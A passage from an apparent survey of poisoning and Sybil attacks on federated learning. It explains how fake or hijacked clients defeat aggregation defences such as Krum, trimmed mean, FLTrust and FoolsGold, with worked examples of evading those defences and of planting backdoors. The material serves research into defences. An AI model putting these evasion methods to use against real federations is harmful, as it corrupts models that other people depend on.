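Both teams found that the plain average collapses, but they disagree about every defence in the table. The length of training may explain much of the gap, since PoisonedFL relies on small changes adding up. Xie and colleagues trained their digit classifier for about 2,500 rounds or more in the test that measured changes of direction, whereas Mouri and colleagues used 250 rounds for clothing images and 255 for colour photographs. The two teams also used different models and divided the data differently. MPAF lowered accuracy on the digits by only 3 to 6 points under the defences that Mouri and colleagues tested. Xie and colleagues therefore showed that PoisonedFL can defeat these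 defences, but it could do much less damage in a particular federation.

XFED's attackers are hijacked devices rather than fake clients, and each works alone. An attacker trains an honest update on the device's own data, then shifts it in the opposite direction from honest training. It limits the shift based on how much the global model usually changes between rounds, so that the result stays within the normal range of variation.

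Mouri and colleagues chose this design because coordinating many hijacked phones is hard. With a million clients, a 20% share means 200,000 phones, which would need instructions from a common source to send matching updates. Firewalls might detect that traffic, and shutting down the source would end the whole attack. Malware that carries its own instructions avoids both problems.

The argument applies much less to Sybils, because an adversary can run many of them on one machine, where they share information without using a network that somebody else monitors. Sybils without real data also cannot copy XFED directly, because it starts from an honest update. Mouri and colleagues prefer hijacked devices partly because fake clients may fail the server's checks on who can join, so they disagree with Cao and Gong about which obstacle is greater. XFED shows that attackers need not behave alike to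 do damage. Against it, FoolsGold, a defence that looks for clients with similar updates, limited the accuracy loss to about 5 points on pictures of clothes but allowed 54 on colour photographs.

Of the defences tested, Mouri and colleagues considered only FLTrust able to withstand XFED. They object that it needs a clean dataset on the server, which in their view violates the principle that the server holds no client data. That objection is weaker when the server's operator can collect a small sample from volunteers or public sources, which is often possible for pictures of digits but harder for patient records.

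### Inventing the missing data

A fake client that lacks real data can also generate synthetic data. Huang and colleagues at Delft used this idea to build an untargeted attack called DFA, for "data-free attack". Their example is a rare-disease study that invites patients to take part anonymously. An adversary can easily join such a study but may have no suitable data, and it cannot easily hijack the real participants because it does not know who they are.

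The fake clients use the global model to generate images, then train on them to produce harmful updates. In one version, they generate images to which the global model assigns every class with about the same probability, and give them a randomly chosen label. In the other, they generate images to which the global model assigns a low probability of belonging to a certain class, and label them as that class. Both versions keep the update about as large as the global model's last change, so that a defence is less likely to reject it.

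The simulated federation had 100 clients with non-IID data, 20 of them malicious, and the server picked 10 per round. The table shows the model's highest accuracy during training, in percent, under the more damaging version of the attack.

| Aggregation rule | Clothes | Colour photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 82 | 50 | 86 |
| Multi-Krum | 52.6 | 24.4 | 26.4 |
| Bulyan | 59.8 | 21.7 | 19.3 |
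| Trimmed mean | 21.9 | 12.5 | 41.1 |
| Median | 60.9 | 23.8 | 65.1 |

In nine of the twelve combinations, the better version of DFA did more damage than Min-Max, a strong attack that uses honest clients' updates. This comparison slightly favours DFA, because an adversary would not know beforehand which version to choose. The losses also include any drop in accuracy that the defences cause without an attack. Huang and colleagues note that the median does poorly on the colour photographs even without an attack, because it discards useful information from clients with unusual data.

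The small rounds probably helped the attackers. When a fifth of all clients are malicious, a random sample of ten includes two malicious clients on average, but about a third of rounds include three or more. A defence set to expect two would often face more.

Huang and colleagues also proposed a defence, REFD, in which the server tests each client's model on a reference dataset and rejects models that favour one class or make low-confidence predictions. REFD brought accuracy close to its level without an attack. Like FLTrust, it needs data on the server. It also looks for the particular symptoms that the two versions of DFA produce, so it might miss other attacks.

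Another possible source of data is the global model itself. Xie and colleagues tested a published method that reconstructs images from the way the global model changes during early training. They let 40 rounds pass without an attack and then built artificial images of digits and clothes. A model trained only on the artificial digits misclassified 9.9% of real ones, so the reconstruction was fairly good. But the artificial data did little to help older attacks. With median aggregation, the attack designed around honest updates left the error on digits at 4.7%, the same as with no attack. The same attack had raised the error to 8.4% when it had access to every honest client's model. PoisonedFL, which needs neither kind of data, raised it to 86.5%.

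Generated data can also serve a targeted attack. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* describes one that aims to make the model classify 1s as 7s and stay accurate on the other digits. The adversary first uses real, relabelled data to build a model that makes this mistake. It then alters the pixels of genuine 7s so that training on them moves the global model towards the faulty one. The altered images keep the correct label, and the adversary gives them to its Sybils.

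This attack requires the adversary to control many real clients. By default, it controlled 20 of 50 real clients and gave each one five Sybils, so it held 120 of 150 accounts (80%). When the clients' data differed strongly, the model gave the intended wrong answer for 92% of the targeted digits, 80% of the pictures of clothes and 64% of the colour photographs. An adversary that supplies 80% of the average could do almost anything to a model, so these results are little evidence of what a small group of Sybils could achieve.

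*SPoiL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also starts from real malicious users, but its attack is untargeted. Each malicious user randomly changes the labels in its own data and creates several Sybils that train on copies of the altered data. The adversary changes only the data and not the updates, because the paper assumes that a large system's security would prevent users from tampering with updates.

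The experiment trained a classifier on a public fake news dataset, with the attack starting in the ninth pass through training. Accuracy fell as the malicious users created more Sybils or changed more labels, and the decline accelerated as both increased. The conference slides show these trends but don't give exact accuracies.

Part of the acceleration may come from the growing number of attackers relative to honest clients. If ten of 100 users are malicious and each creates eight Sybils, there are 90 malicious accounts and 90 honest ones. A classifier that chooses the most probable answer can tolerate a minority of wrong labels, but it starts to fail when they become nearly as common as correct ones. The malicious users in *SPoiL* could reach that point without hijacking anyone else if the server let them create new accounts.

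### Training that never ends

A server with test data can notice an untargeted attack more easily than a targeted one, because the model gets worse on ordinary inputs. The server can then return to an earlier version. An attack that fails to spoil the released model may still waste the time, battery power and network traffic spent on training.

In training inflation, this waste is the attacker's goal. Fung and colleagues described the attack in a 2020 paper as a way for Sybils to exploit the rule that decides when training stops. Some servers stop after a fixed number of rounds. Others save effort by stopping when the model no longer seems to be improving, judging this by the length of the updates or the model's error on validation examples. Updates normally get shorter and the error levels off as training nears its end, but Sybils can prevent both and so keep training going.

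In the demonstration, ten honest clients held random samples of handwritten digits and trained a one-layer classifier. Five Sybils, a third of the participants, joined and poisoned the model so that training continued indefinitely. Since a server would probably notice a model that never improves, Fung and colleagues also tried subtler versions that let the adversary choose when training ended. In one, the Sybils poisoned the model for a while and then sent almost empty updates so that training could finish. In another, they gradually weakened their updates.

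Multi-Krum did not prevent this when the server underestimated the number of Sybils. The server has to choose in advance how many outlying updates, $f$, the rule discards. In the experiment $f$ was 2, so at least three of the remaining 13 updates came from Sybils. The attack failed when $f$ was larger than the number of Sybils. Setting $f$ to 6 would therefore have stopped the five Sybils, but the server would have discarded at least one honest update per round. An adversary who can open accounts freely can also add more Sybils than any fixed $f$ allows for.

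A maximum number of rounds, such as 10,000, limits how long Sybils can keep honest phones working. But the limit has to leave room for federations that learn slowly for innocent reasons. In the experiment by McMahan and colleagues, for example, non-IID data made training take more than eleven times as long. Such a delay might come from either Sybils or clients with very different data.

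## Filtering out unusual updates

Many defences replace the plain average with an aggregation rule that discards or shrinks the updates least like the others. These rules come from research on computing clusters, where some machines may crash or return wrong results. Researchers call a machine "Byzantine" if it may send anything. The rules work well when most machines are reliable and the operator can put an upper limit on the number that are not, but a federation with open sign-up guarantees neither condition.

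### Five rules

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious machine can force a weighted average to any value. Suppose five honest clients report 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for one parameter, which add up to 0.7. A sixth client that knows these values can make the average 5 by sending 29.3, because (0.7 + 29.3) / 6 = 5.

The median and the trimmed mean limit this by treating each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define them as follows, where $\Delta_{k,j}$ is the value that client $k$ reports for parameter $j$, and $n$ now counts every client in the round, fake ones included:

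$$\text{median:}\quad g_j = \operatorname{med}\{\Delta_{1,j},\dots,\Delta_{n,j}\} \qquad\qquad \text{trimmed mean:}\quad g_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{k\in U_j}\Delta_{k,j}$$

$U_j$ is the set of clients that remain after the server removes the largest fraction $\beta$ and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values. The server must choose $\beta$ to be at least the fraction of clients that are malicious and less than one half.

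Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. A simple version would pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two malicious clients can defeat it. Alongside the five honest clients above, one could send 100 and the other 16.8, which is the average of all seven values. The 16.8 then has the smallest total and wins. Krum avoids this by counting only each update's nearest neighbours. The server assumes that at most $f$ clients are malicious and gives update $i$ the score

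$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. It adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. The proof that this is safe requires $n > 2f+2$ and IID data.

Multi-Krum averages several updates, so it discards fewer honest ones than Krum. Blanchard and colleagues selected these updates by running Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen update from the pool each time. They left open whether the server could safely score the updates once and keep the best, which takes much less computing. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, with error bounds never worse than Krum's.

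Norm clipping leaves every client in the average but limits the length of its update. In the version that *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) tests, the server replaces each update by

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|/M)}$$

If the limit $M$ is 1, an update of length 4 shrinks to length 1, and an update of length 0.5 stays the same.

### Six Sybils and one parameter

The next table shows the same five honest clients plus Sybils that all send the value 5. The trimmed mean removes the two highest and two lowest values, and clipping limits each value to 0.3, the largest value from an honest client.

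| Sybils | Sybil share | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 29% | 1.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 38% | 1.96 | 0.25 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 44% | 2.30 | 0.30 | 2.12 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.57 | 2.65 | 2.60 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 55% | 2.79 | 5.00 | 2.94 | 0.23 |

Sybils can shift the median even before they are a majority. Two Sybils move it to 0.2, and four move it to 0.3, the top of the honest range. With six, the Sybils are the majority and the median is whatever they send. The trimmed mean removes two values from the upper end, so it fails once there are more than two Sybils.

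Krum resists two Sybils when $f$ is 2. Each update's score then covers its three nearest neighbours, which gives 0.02 for an honest update of 0.1 and 45.13 for a Sybil. But identical Sybils lower one another's scores. With five of them, the condition allows $f$ to be at most 3, and at that value each score covers five neighbours. Four of a Sybil's neighbours are copies of itself at distance zero, so it scores 22.09, just below the best honest score of 22.27, and Krum adopts the Sybils' update of 5.

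Clipping has no such breaking point, because a Sybil can never contribute more than 0.3. But in a real model the limit applies to all the parameters together, so a Sybil can put the whole permitted change into the few parameters it wants to alter, and do so every round. An attacker can also stay within the limit, and in the experiment on health records, clipping did nothing against Sybils whose updates had ordinary lengths.

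*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) combined clipping with random noise and found that settings strong enough to stop a backdoor also greatly lowered the model's accuracy on its main task. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes a backdoor that survives a tight clipping limit even when the attacker has few chances to attack. The attacker predicts the updates other users will send and chooses changes that those updates are unlikely to overwrite. Median, Krum and Multi-Krum can stop this attack, which was designed specifically to get past clipping.

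### Who decides how many are malicious

The rules work under the conditions they were built for. Yin and colleagues spread images of handwritten digits at random over 40 machines, so the data were IID, and had two machines train on wrong labels (0 as 9, 1 as 8 and so on). With a simple classifier, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under the plain average, but only to 87.2% under the median and 86.9% under the trimmed mean.

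An operator who runs 40 machines knows how many there are, and a broken machine cannot create others, so past failure rates give a reasonable upper limit for $f$. In a federation with open sign-up, the server has no comparable record, and an adversary who learns or guesses the limit can create enough Sybils to exceed it. With 1,000 honest clients, a trimmed mean that removes 10% from each end can handle 111 Sybils, and one that removes 20% can handle 250. Krum's condition allows at most 997. The median has no limit to set, but 1,000 Sybils defeat it.

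A server that sets $\beta$ as high as possible to be safe would lose much of the honest data. Removing 40% from each end leaves only the middle fifth of the values. Yin and colleagues warn that an overly large $\beta$ can make the trimmed mean less accurate.

The guarantees also weaken well before the rules break. For a slightly altered Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) limits the squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average to

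$$6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the honest clients' own average squared distance from that average. If there are $h$ honest clients and the server guesses the number of Sybils, $m$, exactly, the factor becomes $6h/(h-m)$. With 1,000 honest clients it is about 6.7 for 100 Sybils, 12 for 500, 60 for 900 and 6,000 for 999. The factor multiplies the spread of the honest updates, so the same number of Sybils can do more harm when data are non-IID.

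Clusters and federations also differ in how data is spread across machines. Blanchard and colleagues list "biases in the way the data samples are distributed among the processes" as a cause of Byzantine failures. In a cluster, the operator distributes the data, so a biased sample is a fault to correct, but in a federation nearly every honest client has one.

### Clones against the filters

In 2020, Fung and colleagues tested how these rules cope with Sybils. They reused the federation in which ten honest clients each hold images of one digit and cloned Sybils label 1s as 7s, this time with up to nine Sybils. They also tried a backdoor attack. Each Sybil held a random sample of images of all the digits, with one white pixel added to the bottom right corner of every image as the trigger and every label changed to 7.

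The server used the plain average, the median, a trimmed mean that removed 10% or 20%, or Multi-Krum. Fung and colleagues set Multi-Krum's $f$ to the true number of Sybils, which is the best possible setting. As before, the attack rate under the plain average rose sharply with the second Sybil. The median and the trimmed mean failed as the number of Sybils grew.

Multi-Krum did especially badly. Suppose that five Sybils join the ten honest clients and $f$ is 5, so each score covers the 15 − 5 − 2 = 8 nearest updates. Four of a Sybil's eight neighbours are other Sybils with almost identical updates. An honest client has no such near neighbours, because every other client holds a different digit or wrong labels. If the remaining distances are about equal, a Sybil's score is about half that of an honest client.

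Multi-Krum therefore discards five honest clients and keeps all five Sybils. The Sybils' share of the average rises from a third to a half, so the attack does better than it would without filtering. If the five discarded clients are a random selection of the honest ones, there is a 50% chance that they include the only client with real 1s.

Giving each client a single digit is an extreme division of the data that favors the attacker. With IID data, honest updates would lie closer together, so the Sybils' uniformity would give them less of an advantage. With eight or nine Sybils, the experiment also violates the condition $n > 2f+2$, so Krum's theoretical guarantee does not apply. With fewer Sybils, Multi-Krum has problems because it treats closeness as a sign of honesty, and Sybils' updates are usually closer to one another than honest clients' updates are.

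### Clean data on the server

Some newer rules are meant to work even when most clients are malicious. They usually rely on a small dataset that the server's operator has collected and checked, instead of on an honest majority.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, used fewer than 100 such examples, which they call the root dataset. In every round the server trains on them as a client would and obtains its own update, $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client a trust score $t_i$, the cosine similarity between the client's update and its own, or zero if the similarity is negative. It rescales all updates to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them by trust score:

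$$t_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right),\qquad g=\frac{1}{\sum_i t_i}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

An attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error on handwritten digits from 10% to 90%, while FLTrust's error stayed at 4% under every attack in the main tests. FLTrust's error was also 4% when 60% of the clients colluded in an attack adapted to it, the same as plain averaging with no attack. Other teams' results vary. The PoisonedFL attack severely degraded FLTrust's digit classifier in tests by Xie and colleagues, but lowered its accuracy by only about seven points in tests by Mouri and colleagues.

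The trust score limits the influence of each Sybil but not the number of Sybils. Suppose ten honest clients have a similarity of 0.5 to the server's update, and 100 Sybils all send the same update, with a similarity of only 0.1. The honest clients' scores add up to 5 and the Sybils' to 10, so the Sybils have two thirds of the weight in the average. If the honest clients' differences from the server's update cancel out, the model moves 0.23 times the length of $\Delta_0$ in the server's direction and 0.66 times that length in a direction the adversary chose.

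A keyboard maker could collect its root dataset from volunteers or public text, but Cao, Fang and colleagues found that FLTrust works well only if this dataset does not differ too much from the clients' data overall. A server that has never seen the clients' data cannot check this. An honest client whose dialect is missing from the root dataset may get a score near zero, as a Sybil might. If the adversary targets inputs that the root dataset does not contain, the server's own update gives little indication of the right answer.

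Fung and colleagues had earlier found that Sybils easily defeat RONI, another defence that relies on a validation dataset. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, propose a defence that needs only an honest server with trustworthy data and one honest client, and the server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. They suggest that the data could predate the federation or that a trusted client could temporarily act as the server. Using a trusted client is more suitable for a group of hospitals than for a large network of anonymous phones.

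### Seven images for every client

In *FedGuard*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report good results with 90% of clients malicious and a much smaller dataset. Their seed dataset is 0.01% of the full dataset, or about seven images for handwritten digits. The server copies it 100 times and sends it to every client to train on along with the client's own data. A normally trained model should be very confident about these images, and poisoning should reduce that confidence.

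Before the federation starts, the server trains 100 "shadow" models on the seed images, some normally and some with known attacks. It picks one normal model as a reference and measures how much each of the others differs from it in confidence. It then trains a classifier on these differences to separate honest from malicious models. During the federation, the server applies the classifier to every client's model and averages only those that pass. If none pass, it uses the client model closest to the reference.

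The main test had 30 clients, 27 of them malicious, and ran for 30 rounds. The malicious clients used seven different attacks at the same time. The table shows percent accuracy on strongly non-IID data.

| Aggregation rule | Digits | Clothes | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 97.3 | 85.9 | 99.2 |
| FedGuard | 92.9 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Loss-based rejection | 9.6 | 9.8 | 86.7 |
| Median | 64.0 | 56.1 | 0.3 |
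| FLTrust | 27.4 | 46.6 | 0.3 |

Loss-based rejection keeps the updates that most reduce the error on clean data held by the server. The comparison disadvantages FLTrust because its root dataset was limited to the size of the seed dataset. With only seven images, it could not include all ten digits, so FLTrust's reference update was poor from the start.

The median's 64% on digits is surprising, since a median should be useless when 27 of 30 clients are malicious. It probably did this well because the seven attacks pulled the model in different directions and some were mild, such as halving the parameters. An adversary who owns all 27 accounts would have them push the same way, as in the one-parameter example.

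FedGuard relies on the seed images and a list of known attacks instead of an honest majority. A server without client data can have both, but every Sybil also receives the images. An adversary can train its own reference model on them and adjust its poisoned update until the resulting model's confidence on those few images looks normal. None of the seven attacks does this. In a smaller test, FedGuard excluded all seven malicious clients in every round, including one with a backdoor, but those clients followed fixed recipes. The results are therefore good evidence that FedGuard works against careless attackers, but little evidence about attackers who know how the check works.

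### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that a limited number of malicious clients cannot change the model's prediction, whatever they send. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains many separate models and combines their predictions by vote, which makes such a proof possible.

In one version, the server applies a fixed formula, called a hash, to each client's user ID to assign the client to a group as if at random. Each group trains its own model, the models vote, and the answer with the most votes wins. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so it can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up. If 400 of 500 models classify an image as a 3 and 60 classify it as an 8, then 169 malicious clients can at most narrow the vote to 231 against 229, and the answer is still 3.

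Cao, Zhang and colleagues divided a standard set of digit images evenly among 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, and split the clients into 500 groups. For 81% of the test images, the correct answer won by too large a margin for the malicious clients to overturn. They also proved that the method cannot guarantee more without assumptions about how the groups train.

The guarantee is limited because the lead can never exceed the number of groups. Even if all 500 models agree, an adversary that corrupts more than half of them decides the answer. About 350 Sybils with random IDs would reach half of the groups on average. Cao, Zhang and colleagues use IDs because clients cannot change them after registration, but an adversary can register new accounts. If it can work out which group an account belongs to, it can abandon accounts in groups it already controls, so it needs to keep only about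 250.

Adding groups raises the limit, but every prediction then requires more models. To withstand 10,000 Sybils among a million phones, the server would need more than 20,000 groups of about 50 phones each, and every prediction would require a model from each group. With a next-word predictor of five million parameters, that is more than 100 billion parameters, far too many for a phone keyboard.

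A closed federation can use the other version of FLCert, in which every possible group of a certain size trains a model that votes. Twelve hospitals form 220 groups of three. One malicious hospital affects 55 of them, and two affect 100, which leaves 120 honest votes. Three affect 136, enough to win the vote. A unanimous vote therefore withstands any two corrupt hospitals, provided that the twelve members really are twelve different hospitals.

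## Comparing clients with one another over time

Multi-Krum accepts clones because it treats similar updates as a sign of honesty. FoolsGold, a defence that Fung and colleagues published in 2018 and revised in 2020, treats similarity as a sign of an attack, since Sybils that share a goal send similar updates and honest clients with different data usually don't. The server lowers the weight of clients whose updates resemble one another and does not penalise clients whose updates are unusual. FoolsGold requires no limit on the number of Sybils, no clean dataset and no change to the clients' training program.

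### From similarity to weight

The server repeats five steps in every round:

1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent since training began. Client $i$'s total is $H_i$. Clients train on random batches of examples, which blurs any single update, but the random differences tend to cancel out in the total.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between the totals of every two clients. The comparison ignores parameters that matter little to the model's predictions, or gives them less weight. FoolsGold judges this by the size of the parameters in the model's last layer. Client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client is $v_i$.
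3. It "pardons" clients that resemble somebody more suspicious than themselves. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $s_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$.
4. It gives each client the provisional weight $\alpha_i = 1-\max_j s_{ij}$ and divides all these weights by the largest, so at least one client always keeps full weight.
5. It replaces each $\alpha_i$ by the following value, raising negative results to 0 and lowering results above 1 to 1:

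$$\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5$$

The last step uses the logit function, which pushes weights towards the extremes. A provisional weight below about 0.38 becomes 0, and one above about 0.62 becomes 1. The server then multiplies each client's update by its final weight and combines the results.

In an example federation of five clients, two are Sybils with a similarity of 0.95 to each other. One honest client has data resembling the Sybils' and a similarity of 0.5 to them. The other two honest clients have a similarity of 0.2 to each other and less to everyone else. The table shows one client of each kind.

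| | Sybil | Honest client resembling the Sybils | Other honest client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| After pardoning | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Provisional weight | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Divided by the largest (0.80) | 0.06 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Final weight | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Pardoning makes no difference to the final weights here, but it would if the second client had a similarity of 0.7 to the Sybils. That client's final weight would then be 0 without pardoning and 0.93 with it, because pardoning lowers its similarity to 0.7 × 0.7/0.95, or 0.52.

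The logit step matters when there are many Sybils. Without it, each Sybil in the table would keep a weight of 0.06. That is negligible for two Sybils, but 990 of them would have a combined weight of about 62, while ten honest clients would have at most 10.

### Ten honest clients against 990 Sybils

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on four datasets: handwritten digits, photographs of ten people's faces, network-traffic records in 23 classes, and product reviews in 50 classes. Each honest client held the data for one class, so there were 10, 10, 23 and 50 honest clients. The attacks included five Sybils with one goal, five groups of five Sybils with a different goal for each group, and, on the digits, 990 Sybils against the ten honest clients.

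In most of these attacks, including the one with 990 Sybils, FoolsGold stopped the poisoning and the model remained accurate. Larger groups were easier to detect because the server had more similar clients to compare. Fung and colleagues also used five Sybils to try every combination of a true digit and a wrong one, and the highest attack rate was 2%.

Other tests removed parts of FoolsGold one at a time. Without the logit step, the 990 Sybils succeeded. Without pardoning, the model made more mistakes on normal network traffic, because it penalised honest clients. The summed history mattered when each Sybil mixed mislabelled images with correct ones and trained on one image at a time, which made single updates erratic. The main tests, however, used neither the history nor the restriction to important parameters, so comparing the updates of a single round was enough against Sybils that did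 not try to hide.

Giving each class to one client suits FoolsGold because it makes honest clients as different as possible. Fung and colleagues therefore varied the mixture of data among the honest clients in five steps, from a single class each to a random sample of all the data, and did the same for five Sybils. The attack rate stayed below 1% for both digits and faces in all 25 combinations, even when honest clients had random samples and only a tenth of each Sybil's images had wrong labels.

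That result is better than the method guarantees. The method's proof assumes that honest clients' long-run similarity stays below about 0.38 and that Sybils' similarity exceeds about 0.62. If honest clients resembled one another at 0.6 and Sybils at 0.8, dividing by the largest weight would restore honest clients to full weight but also give each Sybil half weight. Twenty Sybils would then have as much total weight as ten honest clients. Comparing summed updates makes this more likely, because summing brings out whatever honest clients with similar data have in common.

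FoolsGold was weakest against a lone attacker, which has no accomplices sending similar updates. On the network-traffic data, the server penalised an honest client for apparently colluding with the attacker. When a single client tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model read marked digits as 7s, the attack failed, but overall accuracy fell below 80% because the model recognised real 7s poorly.

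These mistakes result from the pardoning rule, which helps an honest client only if the attacker resembles another client even more. A lone attacker's closest match is the honest client, so both have the same highest similarity and neither is pardoned. An adversary might exploit this by training one Sybil on correctly labelled 1s, so that the honest client with real 1s appears to have a duplicate and loses its weight. The published tests did not include such an attack.

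To handle lone attackers, Fung and colleagues added Multi-Krum to their defence and set it to discard one update per round. Together, the two defences stopped five Sybils and a separate single attacker at the same time, which neither did alone. But choosing how many updates to discard again requires the server to know how many lone attackers there are. An adversary could give each of ten Sybils a different goal, and the server would then face ten lone attackers.

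### The price of looking different

Fung and colleagues also attacked their own defence. In the first attack, two Sybils add opposite disturbances to their poisoned updates. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the poisoned updates and $\zeta$ is the disturbance, they send

$$a_1+\zeta \quad\text{and}\quad a_2-\zeta$$

Suppose an attacker wants to raise one parameter by 1, and a second parameter has no effect on the model. Two Sybils send (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine similarity of these updates is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8, so they look very different. They still add up to (2, 0), the same as two plain poisoned updates of (1, 0).

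The attack succeeded on handwritten digits when the server compared all the parameters. Many of these correspond to pixels in the black background, where disturbances don't weaken the attack. When the server compared only the most important 10% or fewer, the disturbances dropped out of the comparison and the attack rate fell to nearly zero. When it compared only about 1%, honest clients started to look alike too, and the model became less accurate. Weighting parameters by importance worked about as well as the best cut-off.

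This protection is harder to provide for deep neural networks. Fung and colleagues compared only the last layer of the face-recognition models, because they had no reliable way to tell which parameters in the earlier layers matter. The larger of those models has 128 million parameters, nearly all in the earlier layers, so Sybils might place their common change there.

In the second attack, each Sybil keeps its own copy of the history that the server would compute. It sends a poisoned update only when its similarity to the other Sybils is below a threshold, and otherwise sends a harmless perturbation. If the adversary sets a low threshold, the Sybils avoid detection but rarely poison the model. Four Sybils that each poison it in a quarter of the rounds have the same influence as one that does so in every round.

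The test used two Sybils on digits, with the server weighting parameters by importance. At thresholds above 0.27, FoolsGold detected and removed the attack. At 0.01, the adversary needed at least ten Sybils for every honest client that held the attacked class, whereas slightly more than one is enough under plain averaging. The right threshold depends on the number of honest clients and their data, which the adversary doesn't know. An adversary with many accounts can get around this by choosing a low threshold and adding more Sybils than it probably needs.

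A simple model shows why disguise costs influence. Suppose the server limits every update to length 1, and each Sybil devotes a part $c$ of that length to the common goal and the rest to a direction of its own. Any two Sybils then have a similarity of

$$s = c^2, \qquad\text{so it takes}\qquad \frac{1}{c}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}$$

It takes two disguised Sybils to match the influence of one undisguised Sybil at a similarity of 0.25, and ten at a similarity of 0.01. The number in the experiment was also ten, although those Sybils hid by attacking less often.

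Without a limit on update length, a Sybil can disguise itself with a disturbance of any size and still push at full strength. Similarity defences therefore work best together with norm clipping. Even then, an adversary can compensate by adding Sybils. With 1,000 honest clients that each hold an even mixture of digits, an adversary attacking one digit needs roughly 100 Sybils under the plain average, and a tenfold increase brings that to 1,000. FoolsGold would thus raise the Sybil share that the adversary needs from 9% to 50%, which is a serious obstacle only if accounts cost something.

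An attacker can also avoid being detected as a group by using only one client. In *Power to the Clients* (2025), Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri describe a "dictator" client that can remove every other client's influence on the model without help. It works out from successive global models what the other clients contributed in the previous round, then sends its own update minus that contribution. The final model is almost the one the dictator would have trained alone, but it still includes the other clients' updates from the last round.

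The dictator's updates point away from the honest ones, so a defence that penalises similarity would not reduce their weight. But the dictator's updates must be about as long as all the other updates combined, so norm clipping would largely prevent the attack. The method also assumes that every client takes part in every round, which suits a small closed federation better than a large open one.

### Comparing a client with its own past

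*FLDetector* (2022) compares each client with itself. An honest client trains on much the same data every time, so its update should change gradually and predictably as the global model moves. Attackers that invent their updates often send ones that do not fit together from round to round. The server predicts client $k$'s update from its previous one:

$$\hat\Delta_k^{t} = \Delta_k^{t-1} - B_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

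Here $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the most recent change in the global model, and $B_t$ estimates how much updates shrink or grow as the model changes. The server calculates $B_t$ from the global model's recent history and uses it for every client.

Suppose an honest client's data favour a value of 1 for some parameter, and the client always sends an update of half the remaining distance to 1. When the global value is 0.2, it sends 0.4. The global value then rises to 0.3. With $B_t = 0.5$, the server predicts 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, which is what the client sends. If a fake client sends 3 in one round and −2 in the next, the server's prediction of 2.95 is off by almost 5.

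The server turns these prediction errors into a suspicion score for each client, averaged over several recent rounds. If the scores fall into more than one group, the server divides the clients into two groups, removes the one with the higher average score, and restarts training without it. The method does not need to catch every attacker, because a robust aggregation rule can handle the few that remain.

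FLDetector's premise fails for a Sybil that actually trains on mislabelled images, because its data also stay the same and its updates are as predictable as an honest client's. FoolsGold could catch a group of such Sybils because their updates resemble one another. Conversely, FLDetector could catch fake clients whose invented updates differ greatly from one another but are erratic over time. PoisonedFL evades both kinds of check.

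Restarting also lets an adversary who can open new accounts prolong training. Each detection discards the rounds completed so far, so the adversary could add a few obvious fake clients at intervals to keep the honest clients training. A server could avoid this by continuing from an earlier model, but that model might retain some of the damage.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) later found that in many cases FLDetector could not accurately detect malicious clients during training. The paper attributes this to non-IID data, which make honest and malicious updates hard to tell apart.

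FLForensics looks for malicious clients after an attack has succeeded and somebody has found an input that the model gets wrong. It identified them with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every experiment. A simpler version, which relied on the misclassified input alone, wrongly flagged at least eight honest clients in tests on colour photographs. The server can then retrain the model without the accounts it has traced, but tracing does not reveal who owned them.

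*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) also reports that existing detection methods often mistake honest clients for malicious ones. It proposes SafeFL, in which the server builds an artificial dataset from changes in the global model over time and uses it to tell the two apart. The server needs no real client data and no long record of each client. But every client receives the same global models, so a Sybil that stays in the federation could build a similar dataset and test its attacks against it.

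Other researchers have designed defenses specifically against Sybils. Samy and Girdzijauskas published *Mitigating Sybil Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) at the security conference ISPEC. *SaFL* (2023) proposed an aggregation rule that changes over time to reduce Sybils' influence, and applied it to face recognition.

### Learning without a server

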